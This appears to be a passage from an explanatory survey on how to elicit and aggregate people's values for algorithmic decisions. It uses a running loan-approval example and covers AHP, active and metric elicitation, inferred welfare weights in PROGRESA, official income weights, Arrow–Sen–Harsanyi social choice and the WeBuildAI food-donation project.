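|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 1 | 2 | 6 |
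| Access | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Profit | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Dividing each entry by its column's total gives the weights, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in every column. The columns are identical because the answers are consistent (2 times 3 is 6). When the answers are inconsistent, the standard procedure takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, which is a compromise between the conflicting answers.

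The consistency check uses m, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With n criteria and perfectly consistent answers, m equals n, and inconsistency makes m larger. The consistency index is (m − n) / (n − 1). Saaty divided this index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria. He took a ratio above 0.10 as a reason to ask the participant to reconsider their answers.

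Suppose the panel member had said that protection is three times as important as profit, although the other two answers imply that it is six times as important. Then m would be 3.05 and the ratio would be 0.05, so the answers would pass, and the weights would be 0.53, 0.33 and 0.14. If the panel member had instead said twice as important, the ratio would be 0.12 and the answers would fail.

A participant who misunderstands the criteria in the same way every time will still pass, because the check only compares the answers with one another. Calling a criterion "six times as important" as profit is also hard to interpret without knowing what range of profit is meant. Swing weighting at least requires the analyst to state the range. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 3 for three criteria to 136 for seventeen.

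### Picking the most useful question

Vayanos and colleagues had to deal with seventeen features when they studied how Los Angeles allocates housing to homeless people. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, while 22,769 housing units had become available over the previous year. Officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority agreed that the existing system served their objectives badly. For instance, Black people returned to homelessness at almost twice the rate of White people. Vayanos and colleagues thought officials could choose between two policies but would find it very hard to spell out a full set of priorities.

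Their method, active elicitation, therefore looks for the few comparisons that would help most. It assumes that an official's utility for a policy is a weighted sum of the policy's features. At first the weights need only meet broad limits, such as being positive and adding up to 1. Each answer then rules some of them out, because someone who prefers A to B can't have weights that score B much higher. People can make mistakes when two options are close, so the method allows answers to contradict the weights slightly, up to a fixed total.

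After the last question, many sets of weights usually remain possible. The algorithm recommends the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This can be the policy with the highest guaranteed utility or the one with the lowest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the ideal one.

The algorithm chooses each new question by the same cautious method, robust optimisation. For every pair of policies it could present, it computes what it would recommend after each possible answer, then picks the pair whose less helpful answer leaves the best guarantee. If the questions have to go on paper, or everyone has to get the same ones, it can choose the whole set in advance. Choosing a set took up to about three hours of computing for problems of realistic size, compared with under a second per question when adapting to the answers.

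Several earlier methods chose the question that would shrink the range of possible weights the most. This can waste a question, as the lending example shows. Suppose b lies between 5 and 15, and the lender is choosing between two policies that are equally good at b = 7. Asking whether an applicant would take a loan with a 67 per cent chance of repayment splits the range in the middle, at b = 10. If the applicant says yes, b is between 5 and 10, and the lender still doesn't know which policy is better. Asking about a 58 per cent chance splits the range at b = 7, so either answer tells the lender which policy to pick, even though the exact value of b is still uncertain.

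For the housing study, Vayanos and colleagues used records of 22,165 single adults from 16 communities to construct 25 candidate policies. Each policy was a short decision tree that assigned people a chance of getting permanent supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only. Each policy had seventeen features. One was the expected number of people who would still have housing a year later, two described how simple the rules were, and the rest concerned fairness by race, gender and age. After seven questions, the algorithm consistently found the best policy if respondents made no errors, and one of the top six if they did.

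Those respondents were simulated Los Angeles officials. They followed the weighted-sum model that the algorithm assumes, so the test can't show how well the algorithm would work for, say, an official who refuses any policy that leaves one group far behind, however good it is otherwise.

Johnston, Blessenohl and Vayanos proposed this approach in *Preference Elicitation and Aggregation to Aid with Patient Triage*, for committees deciding which COVID-19 patients to treat first. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) then tested it with workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who compared policies for allocating scarce resources to patients. The carefully chosen questions led to a policy the worker preferred in 21 per cent more cases than random questions did. This is better evidence than the simulations, because real people judged the recommendations.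 But the workers were not treating patients, and a triage doctor might think that a weighted sum of policy features describes the job poorly.

### Choosing between classifiers

Metric elicitation applies paired comparisons to prediction models. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced it in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). A person who can't say how many wrongly refused applicants are as bad as one default may still be able to say which of two models they prefer.

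Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants whose chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the lender raises its approval threshold, it approves fewer people who would default but rejects more people who would have repaid.

| Threshold | Approved applicants who default | Refused applicants who would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80 | 180 |
| 0.70 | 45 | 245 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 320 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 405 |

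A participant sees only the error counts, two rows at a time. Suppose they prefer the results at 0.80 to those at 0.60 and 0.90, so their ideal threshold lies between 0.60 and 0.90. Suppose they also find 0.70 and 0.80 equally good. Moving from 0.70 to 0.80 prevents 25 defaults but turns away 75 more people who would have repaid, so this participant considers one default as bad as three wrong refusals. Their ideal threshold is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.

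This works because the best achievable combinations of errors lie on a curve. Someone with fixed weights likes one point on the curve most, and likes other points less the farther they are from it in either direction. Each comparison therefore rules out part of the curve, so few are needed. The 2018 paper proves this for weighted sums of the errors and for certain ratios of such sums, and shows that the method still works when some answers are mistaken.

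The comparisons yield a single trade-off between the errors, which combines b and λ. Two participants with different values of b and λ can give identical answers to every comparison, just as the student and the debt adviser named the same threshold for different reasons.

Later work added fairness between groups. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) uses paired comparisons to recover the weights people give to different errors, the penalty for differences between groups, and the balance between the two. An earlier approach recovered only the balance between accuracy and fairness, and required complicated questions about ratios. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to penalties that more than double when the difference between groups doubles. The guarantees cover the number of questions, but not their difficulty. With two groups, a participant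 has to compare four error rates for one model with four for another, and it is not obvious that people can do this reliably.

### Asking about outcomes instead of metrics

In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders chose fairness metrics and set limits on how much unfairness they would accept. Their limits were strict, but they disagreed on the values, and their priorities shifted as they went along. The same percentage could also mean different things on different metrics. The study suggests putting all metrics on one scale from 0 to 1. That would help analysts compare the limits, but participants still couldn't tell from a score of 0.1 how people would be affected.

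In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) start from the consequences of a policy. Their example is a programme that gives people free rides to court, because failing to appear can lead to arrest and weeks in jail. The obvious policy is to give rides where they add the most appearances per dollar, but this favours people who live near the court, whose rides cost less. Using records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, they estimated that a $50,000 budget spent this way would provide $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Equal spending would close that gap, but fewer people would appear in court and more would be jailed.

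A survey asked 297 Americans how they would balance increasing court appearances against equalising spending. The respondents' sex, age and ethnicity roughly matched those of the adult population. The survey described a fictional jurisdiction with equal numbers of Black and White clients, where the Black clients lived farther from court on average. Respondents saw a graphic with five ways to spend the budget, including one that maximised appearances and one that equalised spending. All five were on the Pareto front, so none was worse than another on both aims.

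The vast majority were willing to give up at least some appearances to spend more on Black clients. On average, Democrats and Republicans both favoured roughly equal spending, but opinions varied so widely within each party that the designers could not have used someone's party to predict much about the policy that person wanted.

The average may be pulled towards equal spending because it was the middle of the five options, and people who are unsure often pick the middle. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed some respondents the options in ascending order and others in descending order, which guards against a bias towards the first option but keeps equal spending in the middle. The respondents were also members of the public, most of whom have probably never needed a ride to court. Their answers are evidence about how to share benefits (the counterpart of λ), but not about how bad it is to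 spend weeks in jail.

To turn people's choices into parameters, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues define a policy's utility as the value of its results minus a penalty for differences between groups, and propose varying the parameters until the formula reproduces those choices. Suppose one option yields 960 extra appearances with a spending gap of $4 per person between the groups, another yields 930 with a gap of $2, and a third yields 870 with no gap. Someone who picks the second option gives up 30 appearances to narrow the gap by $2, but won't give up another 60 to close it. For this person, a dollar of spending gap is as bad as losing somewhere between 15 and 30 appearances. More options would narrow the range. Once the analyst has chosen a value, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best policy within the budget.

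People may not want to say openly how much they would sacrifice for racial parity. In an earlier version of the paper, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) suggested showing people pairs of realistic scenarios and inferring the trade-off from their choices. This would produce more candid answers but would again rely on the logistic model's assumptions.

Answers about one kind of decision may not carry over to another. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to choose between making a model fairer and preventing outsiders from working out what its training data looked like. For a prison decision, 73 per cent favoured fairness, as did 67 per cent for a job decision, but for mortgages 57 per cent favoured privacy. A lender that took its weights from a survey about hiring could easily misjudge what its own customers prefer.

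Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, have built a tool that reduces the choice to setting risk thresholds. Participants adjust the thresholds and watch how competing fairness metrics change. In the table of 1,000 applicants above, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 would cut defaults from 45 to 20 but increase wrong refusals from 245 to 320. The researchers want to learn which settings on the Pareto front people consider fair, and whether the tool's design affects those judgments. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the project as a funded research proposal and gives no results.

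The second of those aims matters for every method here. A slider that starts at 0.80 might well produce higher thresholds than one that starts at 0.50, and so might a display that shows defaults in red. A threshold also has the same limitation as a choice between classifiers, because it combines b and λ in one number.

### What each method demands of participants

| Method | Burden | Precision | What a participant must understand |
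|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | About five answers per value | Good for one person, but b becomes vaguer as q rises | Probabilities |
| Time trade-off | A few answers per value | Depends on every year counting the same | Lengths of time |
| Swing weighting | One rating per criterion | Rough, and valid only for the stated ranges | The worst and best level of each criterion |
| Paired comparisons | About ten choices each, from many people | Improves with the number of respondents | Two concrete options |
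| Analytic Hierarchy Process | 3 comparisons for three criteria, 136 for seventeen | Exact-looking weights from loosely defined ratios | "Times as important" |
| Active elicitation | Up to about ten choices | Enough to pick a policy, while the weights stay vague | Two policies, possibly with many features |
| Metric elicitation | Few choices | Good for the overall trade-off, but mixes b and λ | Error counts, sometimes for several groups |
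| Choice among outcomes | One choice | A range, which more options would narrow | What each policy does to people |
| Threshold tool | One or more settings | Exact setting, but mixes b and λ | How results change with the threshold |

The methods that are easiest for participants mostly shift the work to the analyst. Someone had to construct the 25 housing policies and draw the five ways of paying for court rides, and participants could choose only from those sets. A borrower answering a standard gamble needs to understand probability better, but nobody has to decide beforehand which lending policies are worth considering.

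In the lending example, borrowers who have defaulted could answer standard gambles about b that show probabilities as pictures of 100 borrowers instead of percentages. A broader group could then receive the elicited b as a fact and choose between policies after seeing their effects on borrowers and on the lender's profit.

With little extra effort, the lender could also ask the borrowers who answered the gambles to make a few paired comparisons about default. If the gambles gave a b of 15 and the comparisons gave 8, the approval threshold at λ = 1 would be 0.76 by the first method and 0.67 by the second. Whether an applicant with a 70 per cent chance of repaying got the loan would then depend on which kind of question the lender had used.

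## Values inferred from past decisions or set by official guidance

A lender that distrusts its survey answers can instead work out which values would justify past decisions, its own or another institution's, or it can adopt weights that a government has published. Both methods cost less than a survey. But neither supplies b, the harm of default to the applicant, and an analyst who gets b wrong will misinterpret the other values.

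### Working backwards from a threshold

So far the lending example has gone from values to a threshold, but the calculation also works in reverse. Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least a 65 per cent chance of repaying. For profit alone it would have stopped at 0.80, so it seems to give applicants some weight. If t is the threshold, the weight that makes it optimal is

λ = (4 − 5t) / (t(5 + b) − b).

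When b is 5, λ is 0.5. When b is 8, λ is 1.67. When b is 15, the formula gives a negative number, because an applicant with a 65 per cent chance of repaying loses from the loan on average, and so does the lender. No positive weight on applicants can justify making that loan. The same threshold is therefore consistent with a lender that gives its customers less weight than itself, one that gives them more, or one that is making a mistake.

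Economists had already solved this inverse problem for income tax, where the schedule depends on one characteristic (income before tax) and affects one outcome (income after tax). *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) extends the approach to programmes that rank people by many characteristics and affect several outcomes.

### Larger gains or larger weights

A household can be near the top of a programme's list because it will benefit a lot or because officials give its gains more weight. Suppose officials rank two households equally, and a cash transfer would do 3 units of good for the first and 2 for the second. Their ranking makes sense if they give each unit 1.5 times as much weight when it goes to the second household. Even if they rank the first household slightly higher, they may still give its gains less weight, because it would benefit more from the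 transfer.

Björkegren and colleagues applied this reasoning to PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that the Mexican government started in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The government brought 320 randomly chosen villages into the programme in 1998 and made 186 others wait until 2000, so comparing the two groups shows what the money did. On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16 per cent and slightly reduced sickness among young children, but hardly affected school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

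The second step fits a formula to the programme's ranking of 7,767 households. It scores each household as

w × (k₁g₁ + k₂g₂ + k₃g₃ + a).

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the estimated effects on the household's consumption, child sickness and missed school, and the k's set how much each effect counts. The constant a is the value of receiving the transfer regardless of its effects. The welfare weight w depends on the household's income and size, and on the age, education and indigenous status of its head. Software then uses an extension of the logistic choice model to find the parameter values that make the observed ranking most probable.

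An analyst could explain any ranking through w alone by giving higher-ranked households higher weights. To rule this out, Björkegren and colleagues assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much weight it receives. They use fine details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, because officials probably had no view on whether such households deserved more. If two households match on every characteristic in w but differ in these details, the gap between their ranks shows how much the gains count. An analyst who doubts this assumption can instead fix some of the values, such as by giving every household the same weight, and estimate the others.

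Indigenous households ranked well above otherwise similar ones. But once the formula accounted for their larger gains, the weight on a unit of benefit to them was about 17 per cent lower than for other households. A rule with equal weights would have ranked them even higher. Poorer, larger and less educated households still had higher weights after the adjustment.

The 17 per cent figure depends on measuring consumption on a logarithmic scale, where a 10 per cent rise counts the same for everyone. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only the list of who was eligible, and when they used a revised poverty score from 2003. The ranking exaggerates any preference for indigenous households,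 but whether there was one at all depends on how the analyst measures benefit.

Under the fitted formula, 55 per cent of the programme's value came from simply paying households, about 45 per cent from higher consumption, and less than 1 per cent from health and schooling. The share for health and schooling can be this small even though the policy documents emphasised both, because households decide for themselves how to spend the money, and for such choices the k's measure only how far the programme's valuation departs from the household's own. The estimates for health and schooling were also imprecise. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, respondents put more value on children's health than the fitted formula implies.

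### Learning how much a decision maker favours the worse off

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, try to recover a decision maker's whole welfare function, including how strongly it favours the worse off. They assume it is a weighted power mean, which for d people with positive utilities u₁ to u_d is

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p).

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights and p at 1 or below, this family ranks policies in the same order as alpha fairness with inequality aversion α = 1 − p. Lowering p from 1 to minus infinity therefore moves from the plain average to the Rawlsian function. At p = 0 the formula becomes the product of the utilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and at plus infinity only the best-off person counts.

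Each choice an official makes can rule out some values of p. If an official gives two people equal weight and prefers a policy that gives them utilities of 2 and 4 to one that gives them 1 and 6, the official's p must be below about 0.43. If the same official prefers utilities of 1.5 and 6 to 2 and 4, p must be above about −0.33. Together, these choices put the official's inequality aversion, 1 − p, between about 0.57 and 1.33.

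The analyst can learn from such comparisons or from welfare scores that the decision maker assigns to each option. Scores are more informative but less natural, since few officials could put a number on the welfare of a whole town. If the analyst already knows the weights, the number of scored examples needed to guarantee a good fit does not grow with the number of people affected, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people. If the analyst also has to learn a separate weight for each person, both numbers grow slightly faster than the population. When random errors make 10 per cent of comparisons wrong, guaranteeing a good fit takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons, and when 40 per cent are wrong it takes 25 times as many.

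Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on utilities from an earlier project on allocating donated food, which had modelled how 18 stakeholders valued hundreds of possible recipient organisations. They picked an exponent p and weights, generated noisy choices from them, and checked whether the algorithm could recover them. Its estimates were more accurate with more data and less noise. The estimates of p were less steady when the algorithm was given only comparisons, particularly when the true p was negative, as it is for someone who strongly favours the worse off. The choices were simulated, so the test is not evidence that real officials follow a power mean.

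The method also requires the analyst to know everyone's utility under every option beforehand. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that these utilities are never known with complete accuracy, and leave estimated utilities to future work. In lending, where a default is worth −b, the analyst would also have to add a constant to make every utility positive, and the constant affects the result, as it does under alpha fairness. Adding 10 to every utility in the example above lowers the upper bound on p implied by the official's first choice from 0.43 to about −1.6.

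### What the chooser knew and could do

Both methods assume that a past decision was the best one available to someone with certain values. Finding weights that fit the decision is only weak evidence that anyone held those values, because Hu and Chen showed that such weights exist even for classifiers built only to minimise prediction error. The inference holds only if the decision-maker knew the decision's effects, was free to decide otherwise and made no systematic errors.

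Suppose a lender with λ at 0.5 believes that b is 5 and sets its threshold at 0.65. An analyst who later learns that b is really 8 will infer a λ of 1.67, more than three times the true weight. In Mexico, officials set PROGRESA's original rule before the experiment had measured anyone's gains, and they built the poverty score to identify households with low incomes. A low inferred weight on indigenous households could therefore simply reflect ignorance of how much they would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues accept that mistaken beliefs can have this effect, and suggest showing policymakers the implied values so that those who do not recognise them as their own can change the rule.

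Constraints distort the inferred values in the same way. If the lender's λ is 0.5 but it has only enough capital for applicants above 0.80, its decisions will look like those of a lender that gives applicants no weight. Costs matter too, because officials might rank a household low if helping it is expensive. This was a minor problem in the PROGRESA sample because 87 per cent of the households received the same maximum payment.

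Random mistakes do less damage, because the model allows for noise. But suppose the lender's credit model underestimates the repayment chances of group B by 10 percentage points and is accurate for group A. With a threshold of 0.65 on the credit model's scores, members of group B then need a true repayment chance of 75 per cent. If b is 5 for everyone, the analyst will infer a λ of 0.5 for group A and 0.1 for group B, although the lender meant to treat them alike.

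### When past discrimination looks like a value

Prejudice can produce the same figures. If loan officers disliked group B and demanded a 75 per cent chance of repayment from its members, the analyst would again find that a unit of benefit counts one fifth as much for group B as for group A. This accurately describes how the officers behaved, and a regulator could use it as evidence against the lender. Adopting 0.1 as the weight in a new automated rule is a problem, because the rule would still demand 75 per cent from group B and the lender could now describe this as maximising welfare.

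Whether a high threshold is hostile depends on b. If members of group B have no savings and so lose 15 by defaulting, a lender that cared only about its applicants would set the threshold at 0.75. An analyst who does not know b therefore cannot tell from the threshold whether the lender has contempt for group B or extreme concern for its members.

Leaving group membership out of the analysis can hide a policy's bias. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if a policy is racially biased and the analyst omits race, the inferred values may show a preference for an income level correlated with race. They advise including any characteristic that may raise concerns about bias, as well as those that ought to count.

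*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) cites as a warning a Seattle committee that decided which patients would get dialysis in the 1960s. The committee relied heavily on criteria of "social worth" that favoured people of higher economic status. An algorithm trained on its decisions would learn to give more weight to richer patients' lives.

This is a serious problem for one use that Pardeshi and colleagues propose, imitating a successful decision maker in future cases. They argue that considering only power mean functions reduces the ethical risk of using the wrong model, because these functions satisfy standard axioms of social choice. But a power mean that gives poor patients a low weight would describe the Seattle committee's decisions rather well. Requiring equal weights would be a better safeguard, because the committee's bias would then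 show up as decisions the model could not fit.

### Official weights based on income

Official weights don't copy any institution's past decisions, because they depend only on income. The usual formula is

weight = (reference income / own income)^η,

where η measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

| η | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at twice the reference income |
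|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

The weight converts money into wellbeing. An extra £1,000 improves a poor household's life more than a rich one's, so it gets a higher weight even if the government cares equally about both households. A lender that records borrowers' gains and losses in pounds could therefore apply such weights. But if a survey has already measured how much a loan improves a borrower's life, applying the weight too would count the borrower's poverty twice.

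The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which its departments must follow when they appraise significant public spending, uses an η of 1.3. The weights depend on the median income of the group in question relative to the national median, both adjusted for household size and composition. Analysts must show the weighted results next to unweighted ones. The 1.3 is an estimate from a review of international evidence. However, for discounting future benefits, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumed a value of 1.0 for a closely related quantity in February 2026, while citing estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

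These weights don't reflect differences in wealth. Two borrowers on half the median income both get a weight of 2.46, even if one has savings and loses 5 from a default while the other loses 15. If the lender's profits have a weight of 1, the best threshold is 0.55 for the first borrower and 0.75 for the second.

The United States briefly had official weights too. In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to let agencies weight benefits and costs by income, using an η of 1.4. Viscusi (2024), in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objected that such weights could make decisions about property losses very inefficient. Under the formula, preventing $100 of damage to a household with half the median income is worth more than preventing $600 of damage to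 one with twice the median. Most of the peer reviewers also thought the changes to distributional analysis were ill-advised, according to *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025).

The revision applied to newly proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The 2003 version then came back into force. In April 2025, the office's director also revoked the 2023 edition of the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 edition (Vought, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). A lender that had copied the American weights in 2024 would have lost official backing for them within about a year, although the evidence on η had hardly changed.

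Analysts seldom use official weights, even where they exist. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* examined 907 benefit-cost analyses from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union between 2016 and 2020. Only five, all British, used distributional weights, mainly for policies that transferred income.

Transfers are the easiest case because it is fairly clear who receives the money. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) addresses the harder problem of benefits that pass from one market into another. If a new bus service lets landlords along the route raise their rents, part of the benefit goes to them, and an analyst who applies the tenants' weight to all of it will overstate the gain.

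## Combining different people's answers into one rule

A lender that surveys its borrowers gets a value of b, the harm of default, from each respondent, but it needs a single threshold. Suppose all applicants gain 5 from a loan they repay, but the half with savings lose 5 if they default and the half without savings lose 15. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to combine their numbers into one table.

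### How the scale changes the answer

Averaging the raw numbers gives a gain of 5 and a loss of 10, so applicants as a whole break even at a repayment chance of 10/15, or 0.667. Because some people may use bigger numbers than others, an analyst could first rescale each person's numbers so that their best and worst results are 1 apart. Applicants with savings then have +0.5 and −0.5, and those without have +0.25 and −0.75. The averages are +0.375 and −0.625, so applicants break even at 0.625. If the analyst instead sets the harm of default at 1 for everyone, they break even at 0.60. With the same answers, lending to people with a 64 per cent chance of repaying therefore harms them on average by the first method and helps them by the other two.

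The survey can't show which method is right, because a standard gamble measures only the ratio between a person's harm and gain, and that ratio is the same for +5 and −15 as for +1 and −3. Each method therefore relies on a further assumption. Using the raw numbers assumes that a repaid loan is worth the same to everybody. Scaling everyone's answers to equal ranges gives each person the same total influence, rather like one vote each, but it assumes that a person who could lose their home has no more at stake than one who could lose a holiday. Setting the harm of default at 1 for everyone implies that a repaid loan is worth only a third as much to people without savings, which is hard to believe.

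### What Arrow, Sen and Harsanyi showed

One way to avoid comparing people's scales is to use only their rankings. But in 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three mild conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two. No single person may always get their way.

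Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that replacing rankings with utilities doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem if an analyst may stretch or shift each person's scale independently. Comparing utilities between people does help, and different rules need different comparisons. To add utilities, an analyst must know whether one person's gain is bigger than another's loss, but not which of them is better off overall. Maximin, the Rawlsian rule, requires knowing who is worst off, but not by how much.

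Sen also pointed out that rough comparisons can be enough. Suppose the analyst is sure only that one unit on the scale of applicants without savings is worth between a third of a unit and one unit on the other applicants' scale. The break-even point then lies between 0.60 and 0.667. Lending above 0.667 helps applicants on average and lending below 0.60 harms them, so the exact ratio matters only between those two values.

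John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, chooses between gambles as expected utility theory requires, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But the proof doesn't determine the weights. Like λ, they have meaning only relative to a scale, so whoever picks the scale is also deciding how much each person counts. Evidence about how default affects people can inform that decision, but it remains a value judgement. Sen also objected that utilities derived from gambles describe how people choose under risk, which may differ from how well their lives go.

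### Who gains from each rule

Suppose that 70 of 100 borrowers have savings and 30 do not, and that repayment chances in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a threshold t, borrowers with savings gain 5t(1 − t) on average, and those without gain 5(1 − t)(2t − 1). The first group would choose a threshold of 0.50 and the second 0.75. The table leaves out the lender's interests.

| Rule | Threshold | Who gains |
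|---|---|---|
| Average of the raw numbers | 0.62 | Larger groups, and people with more at stake |
| Average after rescaling to a range of 1 | 0.58 | Larger groups, whatever their stakes |
| Median of the preferred thresholds | 0.50 | The majority |
| Borda voting | 0.50 or 0.60 | Depends on the list of options |
| Equal weight per group | 0.67 | Members of small groups |
| Maximin | 0.75 | The worst-off group, however small |
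| Nash welfare (the product of all utilities) | 0.66 | People who would otherwise end up with very little |

The median doesn't reflect how much the minority stands to lose. If their loss from default were 50 instead of 15, the threshold would still be 0.50. Maximin doesn't depend on how many people are in each group, so it would give a threshold of 0.75 even if only one borrower in the hundred had no savings.

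In Borda voting, each person ranks the options, the last option gets no points, and each higher place earns one more. With thresholds of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, 0.50 wins by 140 points to 100 and 60. If someone adds 0.92 and 0.95 to the list, 0.60 wins by 300 points to 280, although nobody ranks either addition first. This happens because borrowers without savings prefer even those very strict thresholds to 0.50, so they rank 0.50 last. Such dependence on other options violates Arrow's second condition and gives whoever writes the list some power over the result.

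Giving each group equal weight makes each borrower without savings count 2.3 times as much as one with savings. The resulting threshold also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If the analyst split the savers into homeowners and tenants and gave each of the three groups a third of the weight, the threshold would fall from 0.67 to 0.63.

Nash welfare has an unusual advantage, because multiplying one person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which option has the highest product. If the analyst doubled all the numbers for people without savings, the chosen option would move from 0.62 to 0.66 under the average and from 0.75 to 0.67 under maximin, but would stay at 0.66 under Nash welfare. Nash welfare needs an agreed zero, though, which here is the outcome where the lender makes no loans.

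### WeBuildAI and the food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest attempt to build a rule this way. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens with surplus food call the organisation, a dispatcher picks a charity to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher might place more than 100 donations, often choosing charities by convenience, and 20 per cent of the charities were getting 70 per cent of the food. Sending food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers, and staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

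The participants were 3 members of staff, 8 recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (one of them a couple) and 6 donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues reasoned that they rarely know where the food comes from, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so charity staff spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 paired comparisons between possible recipients. The recipients varied in travel time, size, poverty, income, access to fresh food and how recently they had received a donation. Software fitted a weighted sum of those features to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and 15 did. When these 15 saw both models without labels, 10 chose the one fitted to their comparisons and 5 chose the one they had written.

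The two methods sometimes gave different results for the same person. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule, but gave more weight to travel time in the comparisons, which reminded her of daily operations. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons. A participant from a charity kept his written rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his later choices and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

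For every new donation, all 23 models rank the eligible charities, and Borda voting combines the rankings. Procaccia (2026), one of the project's co-authors, says in the lecture *Social Choice and AI* that Borda suits imperfect models because their errors are unlikely to swap two charities whose scores are far apart.

Lee and colleagues weighted the groups' votes by asking participants how to divide them. On average, participants gave 46 per cent to staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Even donors mostly ranked themselves last or tied for last, because they have no part in what happens after the food leaves. With only three staff, each had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each charity and fewer than 2 for each donor. This is a reasonable way to reward knowledge of the operation, but it also gives the most power to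 the organisation whose habits the algorithm was supposed to correct.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between charities (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of charities | about 5% | about 20% | – |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |
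| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |

The algorithm sent food to more charities and to poorer areas without longer drives. But choosing charities at random spread it even more evenly, so much of the improvement in the Gini index reflects how uneven the dispatchers' choices were. The test also didn't include an algorithm that the researchers had designed on their own, so it supports using an algorithm of this kind but can't show how much the participation added.

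Everyone interviewed said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to 412 Food Rescue after taking part. One volunteer called the result fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the organisation less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access. The interviewees had all chosen to take part, and a charity that had declined might judge the algorithm differently.

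The system was a decision aid that showed a dispatcher the top twelve charities and how each group had ranked them. In 2019, Lee and colleagues said their next step was to use it in the field. Procaccia's 2026 lecture presents the interface and the test on past donations, but still includes no results from live use.

### Reward functions and compromise functions

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) uses utilities instead of rankings. Each stakeholder has a reward function, which scores every combination of decision and outcome from 0 to 1 for a given case. One model learns these scores from examples, and another predicts how likely each outcome is. Each stakeholder's expected reward, E, from a possible decision is the sum of its outcome scores, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A compromise function then picks the decision based on these expected rewards.

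Suppose a full loan has expected rewards of 0.20 for the bank, 0.95 for the applicant and 0.70 for the regulator. A smaller loan has 0.45, 0.60 and 0.65, and a refusal has 0.70, 0.10 and 0.40. In the table, d is a stakeholder's reward if there is no agreement (0 here), and u is their highest expected reward from any decision.

| Compromise function | Picks the decision with | Choice here |
|---|---|---|
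| Sum | The highest total of E | Full loan |
| Maximin | The highest minimum of E | Smaller loan |
| Nash bargaining | The highest product of (E − d) | Smaller loan |
| Proportional fairness | The highest total of log E | Smaller loan |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The highest minimum of (E − d)/(u − d) | Smaller loan |
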